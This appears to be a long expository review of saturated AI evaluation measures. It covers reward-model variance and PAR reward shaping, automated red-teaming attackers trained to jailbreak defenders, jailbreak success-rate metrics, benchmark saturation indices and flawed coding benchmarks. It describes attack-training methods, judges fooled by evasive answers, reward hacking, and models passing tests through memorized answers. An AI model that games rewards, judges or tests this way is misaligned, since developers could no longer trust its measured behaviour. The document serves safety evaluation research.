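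A reward model's accuracy does not help because it depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 rank three responses the same way as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a policy faster if it scores one good response far above the rest, provided the policy already produces that response sometimes. Best-of-n sampling is different because it uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

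To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several rewards. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. They trained five proxies on its preferences, varying the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own responses. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection. They also made a squeezed copy of the true reward, which ranked responses the same way but shrank the gaps between their scores. The table shows three of the proxies and both versions of the true reward, all adjusted to the same scale.

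| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the variance correlated with the improvement in true reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These correlations come from only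 a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate and flat, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

High reward variance makes a policy change quickly, but the reward model's accuracy determines whether the change is an improvement. Accuracy became more important later in training. When Razin and colleagues trained on a proxy for long enough, the true reward leveled off sooner than when they trained on the true reward itself, and it sometimes fell. Among the four publicly available reward models they used, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

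Learning can also stall well below the maximum reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a policy with one excellent response (reward 1), one mediocre response (0.8) and many bad ones (−1). Suppose the policy gives the excellent response a probability of 1% and the mediocre one 20%. The average reward is then −0.62, so both have large advantages, but the mediocre response is sampled 20 times as often, which makes its expected contribution to the update about 17 times larger. The policy can end up producing the mediocre response nearly every time, and by then the rewards hardly vary. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would prevent this.

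Some ranking errors are therefore harmless or even useful, which makes accuracy hard to interpret. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and compared the results with several measures of accuracy. Their improved measure ignores a ranking error if every response that should have lost still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

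### Flattening the top on purpose

Razin and colleagues treat a flat reward as an obstacle. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, make the reward flat deliberately, but only near the top. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), has an unchanged copy of the initial policy write a reference response to the same prompt. If r is the reward model's score for the policy's response and r_ref its score for the reference, the policy receives

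r_RL = σ(r − r_ref).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the new reward is the reward model's estimated probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference. With several references, PAR averages the probabilities, though one reference was enough in the experiments.

Fu and colleagues base the method on two principles. The reward should be bounded, because very large scores may no longer reflect quality and can destabilize training. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because low scores are safer to optimize than high ones. Applying a sigmoid to the margin r − r_ref satisfies both principles. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is initially close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Raising the margin from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

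The main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B for one pass through about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The length-controlled win rate in the table corrects for the advantage that longer answers tend to have in such comparisons. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

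| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training on the unshaped reward ruined the model even as the reward model's score rose. When the model was asked for an introductory slide about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote a meaningless string of technical and cosmic vocabulary.

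The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% reflects durability more than peak quality, because both figures come from the end of the run, after training on the unshaped reward had passed its best point. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint and mainly lengthens the period in which it is safe to stop training. Simple rescaling to a fixed range also achieved most of the gain, but its win rate declined during a second pass through the data, while PAR's stayed fairly steady. This is some evidence that a reward should level off gradually as well as be bounded. Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the scores.

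A comparison of curves supports the second principle more directly. Sigmoid-like functions centered on the reference score gave higher win rates than the same functions without centering. With a curve shifted to the right, which began nearly flat and then rose steeply, the policy learned slowly at first and overoptimized the reward later. The slow start fits Razin and colleagues' result, since a nearly flat curve gives the initial policy little reward variance to learn from.

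### Why GRPO benefits less

PAR helped less when Fu and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO. They trained four models on a dataset of helpful conversations and had GPT-5-nano compare the answers with those of the initial policy. Training was fairly stable for the two Gemma2 models with or without PAR. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under the unshaped reward fell from about 68% to 52%. PAR reduced the decline but did not prevent it, and the win rate ended near 62%.

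Their explanation is that PPO's critic predicts the total reward less accurately when rewards are very large or variable. Poor predictions make the advantages unreliable, which leads to overly large policy updates. Bounding the reward makes the total easier to predict. GRPO has no critic, so it has less to gain. Results with A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic), which also has a critic, partly fit this explanation. Gemma2-2B's win rate under A2C eventually fell to 40% with the unshaped reward but stayed near 74% with PAR. However, Llama-3.1-8B was stable under A2C even without PAR.

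Fu and colleagues also prove that, with bounded rewards, the variance of the totals the critic has to predict is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.999, that limit is one million, so the proof offers little practical reassurance. The steadier critic losses they measured are better evidence.

Critic stability can't be the full explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B was overoptimized under GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO may also undo some of the flattening, since dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences.

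### When a flat top protects the target

When a model solves a math problem almost every time, the saturated reward hides the rare failures that could still teach it something, which is why researchers worked so hard to recover them. The check itself remains just as reliable when the policy usually passes. With a reward model, however, a very high score is itself a reason for doubt. High scores tend to be overestimates even under the simple noise model, where the proxy never breaks down. If true quality and noise have equal variance, a response that scores four points above average is expected to be only about two points better than average, and the expected error grows with the score. Poor extrapolation adds to the problem, because the highest-scoring responses are often the least like those that people compared.

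Fu and colleagues found this pattern in their own reward models. The predicted probability of beating the reference tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, but less reliably above that. A reward that levels off in this range reduces but does not remove the policy's incentive to pursue scores that may be errors. At 0.8, the sigmoid still has nearly two thirds of its maximum slope, and the slope does not drop to a fifth of the maximum until about 0.95. The policy can therefore still gain by moving into the unreliable range, which may be why some overoptimization remained under PAR.

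Flattening the top of the reward scale also discards useful information when the reward model can reliably distinguish excellent responses from good ones. It would then be better to sharpen the distinctions at the top, for example with rubrics. Qwen3-4B-Base may be a mild case of this. It showed no sustained overoptimization under GRPO with either the PAR or the unshaped reward, so PAR had little to prevent, and the unshaped reward had a slightly higher win rate, about 84% against 81%.

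## What happens when an attack search succeeds almost every time?

An attack success rate near 100% may simply reflect errors by the judge that marks the attacks, just as a very high score from a reward model may be an error. The successful attacks may also all expose the same failure.

### One failure or many

Developers run automated red teaming before release so they can fix failures before outsiders find them. The attacker adjusts to the judge's verdict on each of the defender's responses. In some versions, called co-training, the defender also trains on the successful attacks, so the two models improve against each other.

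A single successful attack is enough to show that a failure exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this use of red teaming to an existence proof in mathematics. The other use is to map the failures, so that developers know which kinds of weakness remain and have varied examples to train on. A thousand near-copies of one successful attack are little more useful for this than a single copy.

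Researchers often count a request as broken if any of k attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 57% at p = 0.1 and 99.6% at p = 0.5. This measure is therefore almost at its ceiling when half of the individual attempts still fail.

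### Success rose while variety fell

In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues co-trained attackers and defenders with GRPO and noticed that the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches. In two studies from November 2026, Tava measured this narrowing and then looked for its source.

Both studies used the loop in which the attacker makes 16 attacks on each of 96 behaviors and is rewarded only for success. The attacker had 14 billion parameters, the defender was smaller, and a classifier served as judge. After every second iteration, the defender learned to prefer a refusal on up to 64 successful attacks. It also trained on up to 32 harmless requests so that it would not start refusing everything. To track progress, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other behaviors and scored them against the original, untrained defender, so improvements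 in the defender could not mask improvements in the attacker.

The diversity measure relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between attacks on behavior b after iteration u. The share of the initial diversity that remains is

Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0).

Tava's first study ran the co-training three times with different random seeds. After 24 iterations, diversity was at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its initial level, although it had risen well above that level early in two of the runs. One broad family of attacks grew from 14% of successes in the first three iterations to 63% in the last three. By the end, every run succeeded on all 26 behaviors within eight attempts.

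The second study compared three arms with the same seed. One repeated the co-training, one froze the defender, and one co-trained with the attacker's learning rate halved. Before training, the attacker succeeded on 4% of behaviors at the first attempt and 23% within eight attempts.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within eight attempts, iteration 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
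| Success at the first attempt, iteration 24 | 96% | 77% | 50% |
| Share of all attacks that succeeded, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Diversity remaining, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity remaining, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with diversity below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

All three arms get a perfect score when measured by success within eight attempts. First-attempt success still separates them, but it does not show that the most successful attacker had lost nearly half of its variety.

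The success-rate ceiling hid the narrowing but probably did not cause it. In training, the attacks faced the current defender. Over the last four iterations, 51% to 67% of them succeeded in the co-trained and frozen arms, and 25% to 35% in the half-rate arm, so the reward still varied and the attackers were learning from it.

### Why the winners took over

Tava found that successful attacks were more alike than the whole pool of attacks on the same behaviors. This held from the first iteration, in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs and throughout the new arms, where the average distance between successes was 70% to 93% of the distance in the pool. Each GRPO update therefore shifts the next pool toward the narrower set. The successes in that pool are narrower again, and nothing in the reward favors more varied attacks.

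A modest advantage in success rate is enough to drive this. Late in the co-trained arm, attacks that began with the most common four words succeeded 62% of the time, and the others succeeded 52% of the time. If each new pool copied the mix found among the previous successes, the ratio of attacks with the common opening to all others would grow by a factor of 62/52, or about 1.19, per iteration, and an even split would become 85 to 15 after ten iterations. Real updates are less regular, but the most common opening's share of attacks did rise from between 7% and 16% in iterations 7 to 11 to between 83% and 88% in the last four. The attacker had almost stopped using alternatives that still worked about half the time. This is efficient for a search that needs only one failure, but not for one meant to map the range of failures.

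The causal chain remains unproven. Tava did not measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely. In the three earlier runs, attack families overrepresented among successes did not reliably grow in the next iteration, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.15.

The narrowing still occurred when the defender adapted, but it came later. At first, the defender may have pushed the attacker elsewhere by learning to refuse whatever attacks had become popular. Diversity in the co-trained arm stayed above its starting level from iteration 3 to 9, and it fell below 0.75 six iterations later than in the frozen arm. Slower progress can't explain the whole delay, because at checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the co-trained attacker retained 0.93 of its diversity, compared with 0.68 for the frozen arm's attacker.

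The defender never removed the advantage that drove the convergence. An attack whose nearest relative in the previous iteration had succeeded was about 14 percentage points more likely to succeed right after a defender update, and about 13 points more likely between updates. Each update lasted only about 12 optimization steps. The defender learned its training examples perfectly but still failed against more than half of new attacks late in the run. As long as some attacks remain easier than others, a reward for success alone keeps favoring them, and weak defender updates only slow the convergence. A defender that trained harder might do better, but this experiment did not test that.

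The six-iteration delay was measured with only one seed per arm. Diversity in the co-trained and frozen arms already differed by 0.16 after two iterations, before the first defender update, even though both arms had followed identical procedures until then. The earlier runs do support a delay, since they kept 0.70 to 0.76 of their diversity at iteration 12, compared with 0.50 in the frozen arm. Tava planned only the first 12 iterations in advance, so the later comparisons are exploratory.

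A single classifier judged every attack and no person audited its verdicts, so some of the favored attacks may have exploited the classifier's mistakes instead of weaknesses in the defender. Attacks also grew longer during training, which affects the embedding distances. Adjusting for length raised the final diversity figures to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84, so part of the measured drop in diversity reflects length.

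A defender trained against a narrow range of attacks can remain vulnerable to others. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best co-trained defender failed on 4.7% of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, down from 18.8% before training. On a collection of *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse) gathered from real users, the failure rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. A competing training method reduced it to 10.3%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training explains the weakness, but they did not test this by training against a more varied attacker.

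### Paying the attacker for variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of making the attacker's word choice more random to diversify its attacks. One improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune, while the other kept the word choice random without changing the dominant strategy. The reason may be that an attacker can phrase the same idea in many ways. In Tava's records, attacks on the same behavior shared as few three-word sequences at the end of training as at the start, even as their embeddings converged.

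Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had already described the problem and proposed rewarding variety directly. They first had a language model produce many different goals, then trained an attacker to pursue them, with several attempts at each goal. The reward was a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length.

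R_example kept the first attempt close to a sample attack for its goal. R_diversity, which applied to later attempts, was one minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. Because the terms were multiplied, a failed attack got little reward for being different. In one version, the researchers removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so only differences in style counted.

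They attacked GPT-4 Turbo and averaged over three runs of each method. Diversity here is an average distance between embeddings.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier novelty reward ("curiosity") | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, one attempt each | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
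| Varied goals, rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with only style counted | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Rewarding variety lowered the success rate moderately on average, although runs of the same method differed a lot. If only the best of ten attempts counts, the attacker rewarded for success alone and the attackers rewarded for variety all reach 100%. As in Tava's experiment, the saturated measure does not reflect a large difference in what the searches found.

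A diversity score is also a proxy, and the attacker can game it. Beutel and colleagues found that padding an attack with arbitrary text easily raised its measured diversity, so they added a length penalty. Attacks from the attacker trained with the curiosity reward scored as diverse but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

More recent results are mixed. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker to pursue any goal described in words. Their best version succeeded in 85% of attacks on goals seen in training, up from 34% without training, and in 29% of attacks on unseen goals, up from 21%. They then added a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set generated by the untrained model. In one configuration, this slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised both success on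 unseen goals and the diversity of successful attacks. In the configuration that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. They ran each configuration once and gave the two rewards equal weight, so better tuning might prevent the collapse.

Their fixed reference set also leaves a loophole, because an attacker can move away from the old attacks by producing new ones that all resemble each other. The successful run avoided this, but Beutel and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by comparing each attack with the attacker's own recent attempts.

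### When novelty displaces severity

When the reward is success multiplied by diversity, a less successful attack can outrank a more successful one. An attack that scores 0.5 for success and 0.9 for diversity earns 0.45, while one that scores 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.40. Once every attack scores 1 for success, diversity decides most of the ranking, even though its weight hasn't changed. If the judge gives only a pass or a fail, a trivial failure in a new style then outranks a serious one in a familiar style.

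Beutel and colleagues' results hint at this. Their main success measure was a general content filter, but they also checked whether each attack achieved its assigned goal. Attackers with one attempt per goal achieved it 15% of the time, while those rewarded for differing from earlier attempts did so 3% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of satisfying the filter and the goal together, and the attackers largely ignored the goal. On a second task, prompt injection, the assigned goal was the only criterion for success. There, the two versions rewarded for variety succeeded 42% and 35% of the time, compared with 32% for the single-attempt version. So rewarding variety seems least risky when the success measure already includes what the developers care about.

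A graded judge could add severity to the reward, but realism is harder to include. Beutel and colleagues consider short, simple attacks more valuable because real people are more likely to stumble on them. Their length penalty is partly meant to favor such attacks, but they note that the field still lacks consistent metrics for realism. A search that must keep producing something new may use up the plausible prompts first and then drift toward ones that no user would write. Padmakumar and colleagues had hoped that the diversity reward would make the attacks more creative, but they could not identify any added creativity when they read the results.

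### Can success rates from different studies be compared?

Developers usually compare success rates when they choose an attack method or claim that a new model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each estimate is valid. Many published comparisons fail the first condition. In one that they reexamined, a new method had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the established one had a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

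They also tested plain repetition by sending the 160 unmodified requests from a large comparison of attack methods to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the judges differed, but a new method should at least beat repetition with the same number of attempts. Some of the requests also weren't clearly harmful. Of ten that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, the researchers found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule.

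Errors by the judge distort the rates further. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. Repeated attempts make false positives worse. With an FPR of 1% and independent errors, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 98% of requests within 392 attempts. A success rate at its ceiling can therefore come from the judge alone.

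Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the judge. They tested eight attack methods on three models with 50 requests. One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a check for refusal words, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. It ranked first under the word check and last under the language model. On one target model, 31 of the 50 final responses only restated the request, which avoids refusal words without giving any help.

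The number of attempts also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues compared two other methods, and one went from leading by 32 percentage points to trailing by 50 when they changed how many responses each method could use and how it organized its search. They did not test these differences for statistical significance, and nobody checked the judges against human labels. Still, reversals this large make it hard to trust a ranking that mixes results from different studies.

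### Measures with more room

Reporting success at several numbers of attempts is more informative than reporting a single rate. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average over many requests can shrink much more slowly because attacks on a few requests almost never succeed. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average chance of total failure would be 1/(k + 1), or 11% after eight attempts and about 1% after 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow improvement seen in practice to such a tail of very hard requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a modest number of attempts per request to estimate how p is distributed across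 requests and predict success at much larger numbers of attempts. It also reports that the ranking of attack methods can reverse as attempts increase.

When attacks break every request within a few attempts, they can still differ in how reliably they succeed. First-attempt success captures some of this difference. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. If every attack in Tava's three arms had its arm's average chance of success at iteration 24, the probability of eight successes in a row would be about 24%, 4% and 0.7%, even though success within eight attempts was 100% in each arm.

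For a strong defender, the number of attempts needed to find a failure is a more useful measure than the defender's score. If each attempt succeeds with constant probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. When p falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4,000, the score barely moves, from 99% to 99.975%, but the expected number of attempts rises fortyfold. Against a weak defender, the number of attempts barely varies because the first one nearly always works.

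The Frontier AI Trends Report from the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, says testers found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across many categories of harmful request, in every system they tested. A yes-or-no measure of whether a jailbreak exists is therefore saturated and shows no progress. But the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly describes the broader change across model generations as an increase from minutes to several hours.

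But search times are noisy. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the standard deviation of search times equals their average. If each of the two figures came from a single search, luck alone would produce a fortyfold rise about one time in 41. The result also depends on who is searching and what they already know, so an expert who has broken the previous model may start with an advantage.

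Cost measures can saturate too. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit for both models, so it can't show which is harder to break. Finding out would take a larger budget or a better attacker.

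## What can a benchmark still show once top scores bunch together?

FAR.AI could not rank its two hardest targets because the testers' budget ran out. Readers of capability benchmarks often have a similar problem. When the leading models score within a point or two of each other, they may be equally good, the test may be too small to show the difference, or faults in the test may be limiting all their scores.

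### Saturated or stagnated

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores don't separate the top models statistically and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has *stagnated*. For example, the five best models on LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions, were within 1.1 points of each other, but at only about 79%. A stagnated benchmark may separate models again when a new kind of model arrives, as earlier benchmarks did.

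Neither condition mentions human performance. Two models can both beat the average person and still differ clearly, and reliable human scores often don't exist.

The second condition is hard to check because the true ceiling is usually unknown. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead. This avoids assuming that 100% is possible, but it also puts any closely bunched group of leaders near the "ceiling" by definition. Their index therefore measures only bunching. It gives LiveBench 0.99 out of 1, even though they describe that benchmark as stagnated.

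### A number for bunching

The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. Let s₁ and s₅ be their scores, as fractions, on a test with n questions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace n with a smaller effective number of questions, m = √n.
2. Compute the standard error of the gap, SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]. Each s(1 − s) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result.
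3. Divide the gap by its standard error, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Compute the index, S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. A value of at least 0.9 counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and anything less as very low.

Suppose the top model scores 95% on 500 questions and the fifth scores 93%, a difference of ten questions. The effective number of questions is about 22, so the standard error is 7.1 points, R is 0.28 and the index is 0.92, which is very high. An ordinary calculation, which counts all 500 questions, would give a standard error of 1.5 points, an R of 1.33 and an index of 0.17, which is low.

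The same scores can therefore get almost opposite labels. Counting every question raises the published index to the power √n, so the choice between the two versions matters most for tests with many questions. The table shows both versions of the index for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through. LiveCodeBench tests programming, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult academic questions.

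| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index counting every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

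Akhtar and colleagues defend the square root on practical grounds. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full counts would give the largest tests such small standard errors that they would almost never look saturated. They also found that the two versions rank the benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept the same label. The paper says most of the others moved to a neighboring label, although three of the five in the table moved by two or three labels.

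A better argument for shrinking the sample, which the paper doesn't make, is that the formula assumes the first and fifth models were chosen in advance, when they are the highest and lowest of five. Five equally good models would still get different scores by luck. If their errors were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest would average about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an index of about 0.07. So if every question counted toward the sample size, five equally good models would typically be classed as showing low saturation. With 500 questions, using the square root of that number instead raises the index to about 0.89.

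The formula also does not account for all the models answering the same questions. If the 95% model in the example solves every question the 93% model solves plus ten more, the standard error of the gap is only 0.6 points, and the gap is more than three standard errors wide. When a leaderboard publishes results for each question, readers can therefore separate models that look tied on their totals.

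The index works best as a rough ranking of benchmarks by how closely their top scores bunch together. Its labels are less reliable, and they don't match the usual test of significance. A gap must be about two standard errors wide to pass that test, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so many benchmarks labeled "low" saturation would fail it.

### What the most saturated benchmarks had in common

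Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly because developers kept using them in their own reports. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation. That count depends on the square root, but comparisons between benchmarks are less sensitive to it.

When the researchers analyzed all the properties together, age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This age trend was modest and not statistically significant by itself. It fits the idea that developers gradually optimize their models for any fixed test, but the data can't establish the cause. More frequently cited benchmarks were also more saturated, but the difference wasn't significant after the researchers accounted for age.

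The effect of size is partly built into the index. If the scores in the worked example came from 5,000 questions instead of 500, the index would drop from 0.92 to 0.78 with no change in the models. More questions reduce noise, so the advice to build larger tests is sound, but the correlation supports it less than it might seem to.

Private test sets gave no clear protection, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. Keeping questions private is also meant to stop models from learning the answers in training. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice. That comparison is more convincing because it involved 31 benchmarks of one kind and 28 of the other, with similar ages.

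Age confounds several of the other comparisons. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the rest, but they were also nearly 21 months older.

Among benchmarks of similar age, those written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate. One of the paper's examples is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but newer models now score highly on its early versions. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second in July 2026. It scored only 30.2% on the third, the highest score at the time.

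### When the ceiling is in the test

SWE-bench Verified shows how faults in a benchmark can cause scores to plateau. It contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests. Software engineers picked the 500 problems from a set of 1,699 to exclude unfair ones.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%).

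Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too narrow. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix with any other name would fail. Other tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also checked for fixes to two more.

If no correct solution could pass those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models were less than three points below that. Their scores could therefore have stalled because they were close to the real maximum, even though they were well below 100%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with and didn't check the other 362 in the same way.

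GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because it had memorized details from its training data. Those problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month improvement. OpenAI then tested models from three companies, including its own, and found that all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions.

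A simple formula shows how memory can decide the ranking. Let e be the share of faulty problems, q a model's pass rate on the sound ones, and g its pass rate on the faulty ones. Its score is

(1 − e)q + eg.

Two models with equal programming ability (the same q) can still get different scores if 16% of the problems are faulty. If one model passes none of the faulty problems and the other has memorized enough answers to pass 40% of them, the second scores 6.4 points higher. This difference is real, but it comes from exposure to the answers. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly measure this exposure, and it stopped reporting the benchmark.

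OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, says that the top score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with human oversight found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

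A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks. The automated review found 200 broken tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 of them. Tests that accept incomplete fixes can explain only about 30 of those passes. On the rest, the model must have met requirements that the auditors considered too strict, unstated or misleading. It could have inferred them from the surrounding code, met them by luck or remembered the original fix.

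Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent these faults. FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked, and most of them are private. In June 2026, its developer addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Some of those errors may not have affected scores. But if the recorded answer is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct answer, and this is most likely to happen to the best models.

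### Full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. In 2025, the best AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) scored 42 in July 2026. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more models and reported that each scored 42.

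The contest still works well for people, since only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The best AI systems, however, can't score any higher than they already do.

This result is much stronger evidence of ability than a high score on SWE-bench Verified. Graders check a complete proof, so a lucky final answer isn't enough. The problems are new each year, and the companies received them only after the students took the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human help and the organizers graded the solutions.

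Six problems are too few to show reliability, though. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would get a perfect score 53% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Companies are also more likely to announce perfect scores than disappointing ones, so a list of companies with full marks is weak evidence of how often such systems fail.

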